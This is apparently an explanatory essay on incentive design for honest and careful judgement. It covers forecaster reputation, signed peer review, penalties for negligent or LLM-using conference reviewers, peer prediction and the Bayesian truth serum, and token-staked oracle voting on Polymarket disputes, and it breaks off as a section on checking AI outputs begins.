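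The damage also depends on what the audience already believes. Suppose good analysts predict the direction of interest rates correctly 80% of the time and poor ones 60%. Clients are 90% sure that Nadia, who has a long record, is good, but only 50% sure about Omar, who is new. After one wrong prediction each, the clients should be 82% sure that Nadia is good and 33% sure that Omar is, a drop of about 8 percentage points for her and 17 for him.

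Some audiences ignore forecasters' scores. *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses the points forecasters earn on the site Metaculus. Its author, a well-known blogger who used Metaculus, wrote that nobody had ever asked for their score before deciding whether to trust them.

The points were also a poor guide to skill. On one question about a Russian invasion of Ukraine, a forecaster would gain 58 points if Russia invaded and 32 if it didn't. Someone who made quick guesses on 360 questions in an hour could therefore earn far more than someone who spent the hour researching one.

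### Signed and published reviews

Reviewers often know who wrote a paper but stay anonymous themselves. The medical journal *BMJ* tested whether reviewers do better work when authors will learn their names (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999, *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*). It sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers and randomly chose which one would have to agree to be named. Two editors who didn't know which reviewer had been chosen scored each review from 1 to 5 on seven points, such as whether it gave evidence for its comments.

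*The academic impact of Open Science*, a literature review, cites a similar trial by Walsh and colleagues (2000) at a psychiatry journal. *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) reports a later trial at the *BMJ*. All the reviewers signed their reports to the authors, but half also learned that the journal might post the report online if it accepted the paper. The table compares the more exposed reviewers with the less exposed ones.

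| | Van Rooyen and colleagues, 1999 | Walsh and colleagues, 2000 | Van Rooyen and colleagues, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would see the name | Authors | Authors | Anyone, if the journal accepted the paper |
| Average quality, out of 5 | 3.09 against 3.06 | 3.35 against 3.14 | 3.40 against 3.36 |
| Recommended acceptance, often after revision | 56% against 47% | 56% against 46% | 62% against 57% |
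| Extra time per review | No significant difference | About 24 minutes | 25 minutes |

Only Walsh and colleagues found a significant improvement in quality, of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two *BMJ* trials make a much larger improvement unlikely, but neither rules out a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about the gain from pay in the pooled reasoning experiments.

The 2010 trial by van Rooyen and colleagues had one more hopeful result. Among papers that the journal eventually accepted, editors gave reviews an average score of 3.50 when reviewers expected their reviews to be published and 3.21 when they did not. But authors' ratings showed no such difference, and this was one of several subgroups, so the result may be due to chance.

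In all three trials, the more exposed reviewers recommended acceptance more often. The difference was statistically significant only at the psychiatry journal, where 18% of signed reviews and 33% of unsigned ones recommended rejection. Signed reviews there were also more polite. Reviewers may soften their verdicts because authors dislike bad news. In the 1999 trial, authors gave an average score of 2.65 to reviews that recommended rejection and 3.20 to those that recommended publication, while editors rated the two kinds almost equally.

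Signing can also change who reviews. In 1999, 35% of reviewers who would be named declined the invitation, compared with 23% of those who could stay anonymous. In 2010, 55% declined, but they did so before learning which group they were in, and most were too busy or never replied, so that figure doesn't show that the prospect of publication drove people away.

Losing reviewers who refuse to sign may even help a journal. Walsh and colleagues asked 322 reviewers to take part, and 245 agreed. Those who refused still reviewed for the journal anonymously, and 57 of their reports scored 2.78 on average, compared with 3.14 for the unsigned reports of reviewers who had agreed. This gap is larger than the effect of signing. A journal that requires signatures might therefore gain more from losing these reviewers than from any extra care by those who stay, provided it can still find enough reviewers.

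None of these scores measures accuracy. Van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledge that a highly rated review can contain mistakes. They cite an earlier experiment that came closer to testing accuracy, in which 221 reviewers commented on the same paper. Reviewers whose names the authors would see were no better at finding its errors than the others.

A larger study, *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019), analysed 18,525 reviews from five journals before and during an Elsevier trial that published reports without requiring reviewers' names. After allowing for trends unrelated to the trial, it found no significant overall effect on willingness to review, recommendations, speed or tone. The share of invited reviewers who accepted fell from 43.6% to 30.9%, but acceptance had probably begun to fall before the trial, and it also fell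 at five similar journals that kept their reports private. The study did not measure the quality of the reports, and the journals were not chosen at random.

Only 8.1% of the reviewers agreed to have their names published, and their recommendations were much more favourable than those of the others. They chose after writing their reviews, so reviewers may simply have been more willing to sign favourable ones. *The academic impact of Open Science* cites a comparison with the same problem, in which signed reviews were 15% longer at journals where signing was optional.

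### Penalties for negligent reviewers

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which now receive so many papers that organisers often require authors to review for them. For its 2025 meeting, the computer-vision conference CVPR threatened to reject the papers of any reviewer whose reviewing was "highly irresponsible". Examples included one-sentence reviews and reviews written by large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots.

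This penalty resembles a fine, because losing a paper hurts whether or not anyone hears about it. CVPR also planned to share each reviewer's record privately with the organisers of related conferences, a reputational penalty with a small but expert audience. CVPR's organisers dropped a third idea, showing reviewers one another's names, because authors might have discovered who had recommended rejection.

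CVPR rejected 19 papers under the rule. Ramos reports in *CVPR 2025 Insights #1*, a company blog post about the opening session, that the share of reviews graded "below expectations" fell from 9% to 6%. The penalty may not have caused this drop. CVPR had also begun to require authors to review and had raised the share of reviewers it honoured as outstanding from 2% to 6%. The people grading reviews also had a new, harsher label, which they may have given to some reviews they would previously have graded "below expectations".

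EMNLP (2025), a conference on language processing, penalised 69 of its 13,048 reviewers. All 69 had at least three papers to review, submitted no reviews despite repeated reminders and never reported an emergency or a delay. A reviewer who submitted a single careless review would have avoided the penalty. The penalty also applied to co-authors who had done their own reviewing, and the organisers refused to let them save a paper by removing the offender's name.

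Shared punishment gives co-authors a reason to chase a colleague who is late, but also a reason to plan around the rule. At ICLR, another machine-learning conference, authors nominate a reviewer for each paper, and the paper is rejected if that person is irresponsible. *Which Coauthor Should I Nominate in My 99 ICLR Submissions?* (2025) analyses how authors can choose nominees to reduce this risk.

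The largest set of penalties came at ICML in 2026, where some reviewers had agreed not to use LLMs. The organisers hid watermarks in the submitted papers, which would show up in a review if the reviewer gave the file to an LLM. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers broke the rules.

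Many other reviewers seem to have broken the ban without being penalised. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey in which 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted to using an LLM. The conference had randomly assigned some reviewers to the ban and others to a rule that allowed limited use. The choice of rule had almost no effect on papers' scores or the final decisions, perhaps partly because so many reviewers ignored the ban. The experiment compared the two rules, so it can't show whether the penalty deterred anyone.

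*Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, an essay on the blog arg min, predicts that reviewers will check for watermarks next time and that the pressures behind poor reviews will remain. Zhong (2026), in the position paper *Want Better ML Reviews?*, also expects watermarks to become less useful, and argues that rejection is too severe a penalty for ordinary bad reviewing. Few organisers would reject a reviewer's own paper for writing "needs more experiments" in every review.

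Zhong proposes a currency instead. A reviewer might earn 1 point for a standard review and 3 more for an outstanding one, and could spend 5 points to skip an assignment or 100 on conference registration. Organisers could then respond to small differences in conduct by adding or deducting a few points. But somebody would still have to decide which reviews were outstanding, and if most points came from completing standard reviews, the system could reward volume over skill, as the Metaculus points did.

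### Having to justify a judgement

Conference penalties mostly ensure that reviewers write their reports. Psychologists have studied whether people also think better when they expect to explain their judgements. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that accountability can reduce errors, leave them unchanged or make them worse.

Research on accountability has found that people are most likely to think hard and criticise their own reasoning if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be reasonably well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached their judgement than in the result. If people know what the audience thinks, the easiest thing to do is agree with it. If they have already committed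 to an opinion, they tend to look for arguments to defend it.

When Tetlock asked participants to judge a criminal case, they tended to give too much weight to whichever evidence they read first. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict avoided this error, but those who found out only after reading the evidence did not.

Accountability does little for people who don't know the rule a problem requires, much as higher pay did little for students who couldn't combine a base rate with a test result. It can also lead people to give more weight to irrelevant information. In another experiment, participants predicted students' grades from the hours they studied and irrelevant personal details. The details made the predictions less extreme, and the effect was stronger among participants who had to justify their answers, presumably because ignoring a fact is hard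 to defend.

A reviewer who signs her report meets only some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. She knows in advance that the authors will see her name, and they understand the subject, but she also knows what they hope to hear. An editor who hasn't formed a view of the paper would be a better audience, so a journal might gain more by asking reviewers to defend their reports to editors than by revealing their names to authors.

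Judging the process, as Lerner and Tetlock prefer, has practical appeal because a forecast's accuracy depends partly on luck. Welton Chang and colleagues, including Tetlock, tested this approach over a longer period in the forecasting tournament that also compared markets with polls. In a study published in 2017, they randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to four groups for ten months. One group was accountable for the accuracy of its forecasts, another for how well its written explanations followed guidelines for good reasoning, a third for both, and the fourth for neither.

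The accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others. Those who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for process, contrary to what the earlier research suggested, and their lead grew over time. Most of the earlier experiments were short, so participants had little chance to learn from their results. Over ten months, forecasters could see which of their habits worked, while a checklist might have held them to an approved way of reasoning that didn't suit the question.

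Holding forecasters accountable for their process had a different benefit, as people who read their explanations became more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both process and outcomes were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group. An employer who wants forecasters to teach their colleagues might therefore grade their explanations as well as their forecasts. A journal editor rarely learns whether a paper was right, so has little choice but to judge the process.

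### Copying the consensus and standing out

The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein formalised this argument in 1990. If good professionals tend to see the same evidence, a professional's mistake looks like bad luck rather than incompetence when everyone else made it too. A cautious forecaster may therefore copy the consensus even if her own evidence contradicts it.

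Clients' doubts about Omar made a single mistake more damaging for him than for Nadia, even though, as a newcomer, he had no reputation to protect. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found a similar pattern in a 2000 study of US stock analysts. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over forecasts far from the consensus, even when the researchers allowed for accuracy. As we would expect, the inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus.

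Owen Lamont reported in 2002 that economic forecasters made more extreme and less accurate predictions as they became older and better established. A famous economist can keep her reputation after a bad year, and she gets more attention for a bold prediction that comes true than for a correct but ordinary one.

The desire for publicity can have the same effect at any age. David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum compared 20 years of US growth forecasts by different kinds of firm. The forecasters who strayed furthest from the consensus tended to work for the firms with the most to gain from publicity. Almost none of the forecasters beat the consensus over the period, so copying it would usually have made them more accurate.

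Copying and exaggeration cause different problems for an organiser who averages forecasts. If nine forecasters copy a tenth, each may look fairly accurate, but their average contains only one person's information. Exaggeration makes each forecast less accurate, but much of the distortion cancels out in the average if five forecasters exaggerate upwards and five downwards. Ranking forecasters by individual accuracy could therefore reward copying even when it makes the crowd's forecast worse.

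### Contests that only the top score wins

A prize for first place encourages exaggeration even among people who don't care about publicity. Suppose eleven people enter a contest where the lowest average Brier score wins and a random draw settles ties. They all believe that each event has a 70% chance, independently of the others, and ten report 70%. The eleventh, Ann, wants to win. If she also reports 70%, everyone ties and she has a one-in-eleven chance.

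If a forecaster reports a higher probability than the others on every question, she beats them when the share of events that happen is above the midpoint between her figure and theirs. If she reports 80% and they report 70%, she wins when more than 75% of the events happen.

| Ann's report on every question | Her expected Brier score | Chance of winning, 1 question | Chance of winning, 10 questions | Chance of winning, 100 questions |
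|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.210 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 72% | 0.2104 | 70% | 38% | 38% |
| 80% | 0.220 | 70% | 38% | 11% |
| 100% | 0.300 | 70% | 15% | Under 0.1% |

Each exaggeration makes Ann's forecasts less accurate on average, but most of them improve her chance of winning. Wild exaggeration is a bad strategy when there are more questions, but reporting 72% still quadruples her chance of winning over 100 questions. Such a small change works because her rivals all give the same answer. In a real contest, where entrants disagree, she would probably have to exaggerate more to stand out.

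Ann's rivals can do the same. If all ten reported 100% on a single question, she could report 60% and win whenever the event didn't happen. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters who care about beating one another should generally report more extreme probabilities than the ones they believe.

The simplest remedy is to pay every entrant by a proper scoring rule, so that nobody's pay depends on anyone else's forecast. This doesn't help an organiser who wants to award a single prize or hire one person. In 2018, Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed using the scores to set each entrant's chance in a lottery. If a score is 1 minus the Brier score, an entrant's chance of winning against n − 1 rivals is

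(1 + own score − average score of the rivals) / n

Ann can't change her rivals' scores, so her chance of winning is highest when she maximises her own expected score, which she does by reporting 70%. But the lottery rewards skill only slightly. In a contest with eleven entrants, someone who beats the others' average score by 0.1 has a 10% chance of winning instead of 9%.

Witkowski and colleagues therefore designed a version for many questions. It holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Honesty remains the best strategy only if learning the answer to one question wouldn't change an entrant's beliefs about the others. A contest on closely related events, such as the results in neighbouring US states, would not meet that condition.

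## Payment by agreement when no answer key exists

A bet or a forecasting contest pays out when somebody learns the answer, but often nobody does, or not in time to pay anyone. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives several examples. A drug company can't check whether people in a trial drank alcohol. A government that adopts one policy never sees what the alternative would have done. If a firm asks its staff how likely it is to go bankrupt next quarter, everyone does best to say zero, because a bankrupt firm can't reward those who gave a high probability.

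When there is no answer key, the organiser can either pay judges a flat fee or base their pay on how well their answers agree. Careful judges who look at the same thing should tend to agree, so agreement can be a sign of accuracy. But judges can also agree because they are all guessing what the others will say.

### Payment for matching answers

The simplest rule is to pay judges when their answers match. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built an online game in which two strangers saw the same picture, typed words to describe it and scored points when their words matched. The game produced image labels very cheaply. It paired players at random and banned some words to make collusion harder.

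Lehmann points out that this rule discards expert knowledge even when nobody is cheating, because it rewards the answer that others will probably give. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", since a stranger is unlikely to know the species.

Paying for agreement can also reward people for doing no work. Suppose Ruth and Sam check comments on a website, half of which are abusive. Each is right 80% of the time if they read carefully, and their mistakes are independent. They each earn $1 per comment when their answers match. If both read carefully, they match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If they both label every comment "fine" without reading it, they always match. The table shows Ruth's average pay per comment, without subtracting anything for the effort of reading.

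| | Sam reads carefully | Sam always says "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth reads carefully | 68 cents | 50 cents |
| Ruth always says "fine" | 50 cents | $1 |

If Sam reads the comments, Ruth earns 18 cents more by reading them too. As long as she would do the reading for less than 18 cents, careful reading is an equilibrium, meaning that neither person gains by changing their behaviour alone. But both saying "fine" every time is also an equilibrium, and it pays 32 cents more than careful reading and takes no effort. Agreement then rises from 68% to 100%, while accuracy falls from 80% to 50%.

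The rule works even worse when abuse is rare. If only 5% of comments are abusive, Sam says "fine" 77% of the time if he reads carefully. Ruth would match him 68% of the time by reading carefully and 77% of the time by always saying "fine", so she has no reason to read the comments even if she is sure that Sam reads them.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, corrects for how common each answer is. It uses each judge's answer to predict another judge's, and pays the first judge according to how accurate the prediction is.

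On the site where 5% of comments are abusive, Sam calls 23% of them abusive, mostly by mistake. The chance that he will call a comment abusive rises to 30% if Ruth thinks it is abusive and falls to 21% if she thinks it is fine. The organiser therefore enters a forecast on Ruth's behalf that Sam will answer "abusive", with a probability of 30% if she reports "abusive" and 21% if she reports "fine". It then scores the forecast against Sam's answer with a proper scoring rule.

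If Sam tells the truth, Ruth expects to earn most by telling the truth too, because her truthful report produces the same forecast of Sam's report that she would make herself. If she is paid $1 minus the Brier penalty and has just read an abusive comment, she expects 78.8 cents from reporting it and 77.9 cents from calling it fine, a difference of only 0.9 cents. The organiser also needs to know how common abuse is and how often judges make mistakes, and it may have hired the judges to find that out.

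Judges can still earn more without reading. If both always say "fine", the 21% forecast scores well every time and each earns 96 cents, compared with an average of 82 cents if both read and report honestly.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum removes the need to know these probabilities in advance. It asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, gives high scores to answers that turn out to be more common than people collectively predicted. For each answer the score is

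ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is a type of average of everyone's predictions. If people predict that 10% of their colleagues will admit to padding an expense claim and 20% do, "yes" scores ln(2) = 0.69. "No" scores ln(0.8 / 0.9) = −0.12, although it is by far the more common answer. People also earn a separate score for predicting the shares accurately.

Honesty pays because people's own views affect their predictions. If a large crowd reads a comment on Ruth's site, those who think it abusive might expect 30% of the others to agree, while those who think it fine might expect only 21% to call it abusive. Ruth thinks it abusive, so she expects the true share to be 30%, but she can work out that the crowd's average prediction will be about 24%. She therefore expects "abusive" to be surprisingly common and "fine" to be surprisingly rare. Someone who thinks the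 comment fine expects the opposite.

Unlike simple matching, the rule therefore does not penalise people for holding a minority view. But it assumes that everyone started with the same beliefs and drew the same conclusions from the same evidence, and the original version needs many respondents. The rule also gives the same scores to a truthful crowd and to one in which everybody swaps "yes" and "no".

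### Attempts to remove the empty answer

*Correlated agreement*, a later form of peer prediction, uses several tasks to make the empty answer worthless. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that early rules had uninformative equilibria that paid better than honesty. In the simple version that *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) analyses, a judge's pay is

agreement on the same task − agreement on different tasks

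If Ruth and Sam always say "fine", they agree on every comment, but Ruth's answer to one comment also matches Sam's answer to any other, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. When half the comments are abusive, careful reading earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, or 18 cents on the $1 scale. When 5% are abusive, it earns only 3.4 cents, because their answers to different comments match about 65% of the time. If reading a comment costs 10 cents, the organiser has to raise the scale to about $3 to cover that cost in the 5% case.

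*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows that a slight change to peer prediction can generally make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium when judges choose between two answers. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proposes a market in which traders earn money for moving the price towards its closing level. If they all repeat the same uninformative forecast, the price never moves and everyone after the first trader earns nothing.

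These rules stop people from profiting by ignoring the task, but people can still coordinate on something easier to see than the truth. Ruth and Sam might call a comment abusive whenever it contains a swear word, which a simple word search could check. Their labels would then always match on the same comment. If 23% of comments contain a swear word, their labels would also match about 65% of the time on different comments, so correlated agreement pays them 35 cents, ten times what they would earn by reading carefully.

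Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that this problem is unavoidable when judges can coordinate using clues that take little effort to notice. If the organiser can afford a trusted evaluator for a few items, they recommend paying judges for agreeing with that evaluator on those items and paying a flat fee for the rest. Judges who don't know which items the evaluator will see have to treat every item as if it might count. They find that this scheme gives stronger guarantees of honesty than many peer-prediction rules and needs fewer trusted evaluations.

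### Players who found the empty answer

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether real people would find these equilibria. Almost 2,000 US online workers played a game about Halloween sweets. In each round, a computer secretly chose one of two houses. M&M's made up 20% of the sweets at one house and 70% at the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player privately received a sweet from the chosen house and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid them according to what they and the other players claimed.

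The workers had to pass a quiz on the rules and could see what others had claimed in earlier rounds. The table shows three of the payment schemes.

| Payment scheme | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all say the same thing | What players did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction, three players | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's |
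| Peer prediction, four players, with low pay for unanimity | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% of games settled on one answer and none on honesty |
| Flat pay, one player | $0.90 | – | Two-thirds of players were honest in every round |

Players in the first scheme earned an average of $1.13 a round, so they profited from ignoring the sweets they had received. The four-player scheme stopped players from all giving the same uninformative answer, but only 16% told the truth throughout the game. Some players probably couldn't work out what to do from the complicated payment table.

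The flat-pay result doesn't mean organisers should always prefer flat pay. Players on flat pay had nothing to gain from lying, and reporting a sweet took no effort. A worker on flat pay may skip reading a long document. The experiment also made coordination easy, with small fixed groups and 20 or 30 rounds to learn in. The researchers ran the schemes one after another instead of dividing workers among them at the same time, and people on flat pay played alone. The result is most relevant to small groups of validators who judge together repeatedly.

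### Telling people that honesty pays

Experiments on the Bayesian truth serum have had more encouraging results, but in most of them researchers did not explain the scoring and only told participants that truthful answers would earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and notes that the claim may be false, since honesty maximises a person's expected score only if others are honest and the theory's other assumptions hold.

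In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared social and financial incentives among online workers who answered questions about a website's content. Workers were more accurate when they were offered money and asked to think about how their peers would answer. Most of the other schemes had little effect. According to Lehmann, workers who were told about the truth serum did better than those paid by a proper scoring rule. Workers who have to predict their peers' answers may read the question more carefully, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the scoring formula.

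Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked participants which brand names, scientific terms and other items they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, so the researchers could detect overclaiming. Participants paid by the truth serum claimed to recognise fewer invented items than those on flat pay. In some experiments, participants also earned a little for every item they claimed to know. This led people without the truth serum to claim more invented items, but had almost no effect on those paid by the truth serum.

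In another of their experiments, participants said how much of their earnings they would give away. Those who had to give the money offered 44%, while those facing a hypothetical choice offered 77% without the truth serum and 47% with it. A similar study by Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee found a smaller correction. Students voted on whether to fund a public good, and 40% voted in favour when the money was real, compared with 81% when it was hypothetical and 66% when it was hypothetical and the truth serum was used.

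Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, tried to separate the effect of announcing that truthful answers are rewarded from the effect of the scores themselves. Participants flipped coins and rolled dice in private, and earned more for reporting heads and high numbers. They exaggerated less when told that an algorithm would detect and reward truthful answers, but showing them their scores as they went added little. This suggests that most of the effect came from the announcement, which might have worked as well with any scoring formula, at least until people found out. Weaver and Prelec have some evidence that the scores also matter. In one of their experiments, participants who saw their scores without any such announcement gradually claimed to recognise fewer invented items.

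These experiments mainly test honesty. Someone who makes up a coin flip result or claims to know a fictional brand already knows the truth, while a validator usually has to work to find the correct answer.

### Agreement that required work

Two later experiments tested whether payment by agreement encourages that work. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2021) asked 1,284 online participants to complete ten forecasting tasks. Some received no incentive for accuracy, some were paid by a proper scoring rule based on real outcomes, and some were told that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of a separate group of superforecasters. Participants told to predict the superforecasters' forecasts were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive. They were about as accurate as those paid on real outcomes, took as long and consulted as many sources.

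However, Karger and colleagues paid the superforecasters for accuracy against real outcomes. The participants therefore had to agree with people who were trying to be right, and could not coordinate on an uninformative answer. The experiment supports using a skilled, independent reference group more than it supports scoring a crowd's members against one another.

Lehmann also describes an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee that made effort visible. Participants had to identify which of two boxes the researchers had chosen. Before answering, they could do unpaid tasks, each of which let them see a marble from the chosen box. Those who bet on the real answer did the most tasks, those who bet on their peers' answers did fewer, and those on flat pay did the fewest. People who did more tasks chose more accurately. The researchers explained the payments fully and never hinted that honesty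 was the best strategy, so the improvement can't be due to intimidation. But in another study, a very similar rule, the Bayesian market, did not make reports more truthful than flat pay.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 payment rules and concluded that the evidence was too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet in science, policy or business. He thinks the main obstacle is their complexity, and Charness and colleagues had a similar suspicion about other elaborate payment rules.

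### Validators who stake tokens

Some blockchain services already pay validators for agreeing with each other, and make them risk their own money. Kleros, an online arbitration service, settles disputes such as whether a freelancer delivered the work a client paid for. Anyone can volunteer as a juror by staking the service's tokens in one of its courts. Kleros then draws jurors at random, and those who have staked more are more likely to be drawn.

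Suppose three jurors hear a case and vote two to one. The two in the majority share the fee and the tokens that the third juror loses. If one side pays to appeal, seven jurors hear the case again. The final ruling decides who gains and who loses in every round, so a first-round juror who disagrees with both colleagues can still be paid if the appeal goes her way. Her best strategy is to vote for the ruling she expects to be final. If she expects later jurors to study the evidence, that may mean voting for the truth. If she expects them to favour the obvious answer, she has a reason to vote for it too.

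UMA, the service that Polymarket uses to settle many of its contracts, holds a vote only when people disagree. A participant first proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, typically $750. Others then have between two hours and two days to object, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). If nobody objects, the proposal becomes final. Anyone who objects must put up an equal bond. On Polymarket, the first objection can restart the process with a new proposal, and a later one can send the question to a vote of UMA's token holders.

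Holders who have staked their tokens then vote over two to four days. They submit their votes in secret and reveal them later, so they can't copy votes already cast, although they can still discuss the case beforehand. An outcome needs 65% of the votes to win, with each vote weighted by the holder's staked tokens. Holders who vote for another outcome or don't vote lose part of their stake.

UMA calls the losing voters "incorrect", but the vote decides what is correct. *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (Chen and Golab, 2026) studies a simpler rule that also rewards the majority and fines the minority. In one case, five of eleven voters ignored the evidence and chose the answer that seemed likely beforehand, while the other six relied on evidence that was right 55% of the time. No ratio of rewards to fines made it worthwhile for those six to report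 what their evidence showed. Larger fines can't solve this, because they increase the penalty for being outvoted by voters who ignored the evidence.

A fine for not voting also doesn't guarantee that people will study the case. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, point out that UMA's fines are proportional to a holder's stake and don't depend on how hard a question is. They value five minutes of checking at about $1. If the fine were 0.1% of the stake, someone with $500 at stake would lose 50 cents by ignoring the vote. Someone with $500,000 would lose $500, but could avoid the fine without checking by guessing the majority's answer.

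### What the voting records measure

People rarely challenge proposed outcomes. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals on Polymarket, or about 1%. Some of the other 99% may still have been wrong. An objector risks a $750 bond, so a trader with $50 in a market has little reason to correct a false proposal. People also have less reason to check when nearly all proposals are honest, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. But a trader who stands to lose thousands of dollars will probably be watching, so unnoticed errors are more likely in small markets.

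Many of the disputes that reach a vote seem to be easy. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 votes from before June 2026:

| Final decision | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Too early to settle | 53.9% |
| Yes | 24.8% |
| No | 19.3% |
| Unknown | 2.0% |

In more than half of the cases, voters only had to notice that somebody had proposed an answer earlier than the market's rules allowed. Honest voters should agree on most of these cases, so payment by agreement is likely to work well. The figures don't show how often voters were wrong on the remaining cases. To measure that, somebody would have to review a random sample of the decisions without knowing how the vote went.

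An attacker might buy contracts on the losing side for almost nothing and then use a large block of votes to make them pay out in full. Liu and colleagues used the records of 3,029 disputed markets to compare the money riding on each market with the value of the tokens that voters had staked at the time. In 24 markets, the possible gain was larger than the stake needed to control the vote, so an attacker could in principle have profited even after losing the whole stake. UMA wouldn't take that stake, because it fines only losing voters and a successful attacker is in the majority. It relies instead on the expectation that a corrupted vote would reduce the value of the attacker's tokens.

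Voting power also seems to be concentrated. When Liu and colleagues simulated a new system using the actual distribution of UMA stakes, one or a few large holders could often provide all the backing an ordinary dispute needed. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) also identifies concentrated votes and low participation as risks. Staking gives wealthier voters more weight, and unlike a trader in a prediction market, a large holder may keep winning just because their own votes decide the result.

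### Two disputed settlements

In March 2025, a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April had about $7 million in trading. Somebody proposed "Yes" as the outcome although the two countries had reached no qualifying agreement, and somebody else objected. UMA's voters still settled the market as "Yes", and the governments did not sign a deal until 30 April.

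Press reports at the time said that one holder had cast about 5 million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. This implies that holders voted with about 20 million tokens, although UMA had created 100 million at its launch. A quarter is well short of 65%, so more than half of the other votes must also have gone to "Yes". Some of those holders may have misread the rules or held "Yes" contracts themselves, and others may have expected "Yes" to win and wanted to avoid the fine. The voting totals don't show which of these reasons applied.

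Polymarket called the vote an "unprecedented" attack on UMA's governance, according to the news site The Block. Polymarket did not overturn the result, and a moderator told users that there would be no refunds because this wasn't a market failure. A newer version of UMA's system lets operators restrict who may propose outcomes. That should reduce the number of premature proposals, but it doesn't change how people vote once a dispute begins.

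The other case had no such clear answer. A contract with more than $200 million in trading depended on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. In late June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers. Several news outlets called the outfit a suit, while others thought it too informal. On 1 July, Polymarket posted a clarification that a consensus of credible reporting had not confirmed that he wore a suit. UMA's voters later settled the market as "No", which angered traders who had bet on "Yes".

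Polymarket's clarification gave voters guidance on how to read the rules, but also an obvious answer to agree on. A holder who was certain from the photographs that the outfit was a suit would still expect to lose money by voting that way if she thought most voters would follow Polymarket. A large majority for "No" is therefore weak evidence that most voters would have reached that answer independently.

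Nechepurenko found 1,549 such clarifications from market creators across about 185,000 questions. Most came after the system had registered the question but before anyone proposed an outcome. Even a well-written question can be hard to resolve. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) gives the example of the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, where Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the title but the market could pay out on only one winner. In 2026, traders sued Polymarket over a "No" ruling on whether the company Strategy had sold Bitcoin by a deadline. The company had sold in time but announced the sale after the deadline.

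Liu and colleagues propose a way for people to challenge the vote. Anyone who thinks the voters were wrong could put up a bond and ask a trusted panel to review the case, and the panel could take the stakes of those who had backed a false outcome. A voter who expects the panel to look at the evidence has a reason to look at it too. In their simulations, which assumed that a check cost $1 on average, rewards of about $120 or less attracted enough voters in 99% of the markets that the available stakes could secure.

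That could have helped in the mineral dispute, because a panel could have confirmed that there was no agreement. Liu and colleagues accept that it wouldn't work for ambiguous questions, because a panel can't fairly fine people for wrong answers when there isn't a right one. For a contract about a suit, it would be better to specify before trading starts what counts as a suit, or whose description of the outfit will decide the outcome.

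## Paying people and models to check machine outputs

A token holder who doesn't want to study a disputed contract can guess how most others will vote. Someone hired to check an AI system's answers can avoid work even more easily, by accepting the answer the AI has already given. Over-reliance means accepting an AI's wrong answer when the checker would have done better alone.

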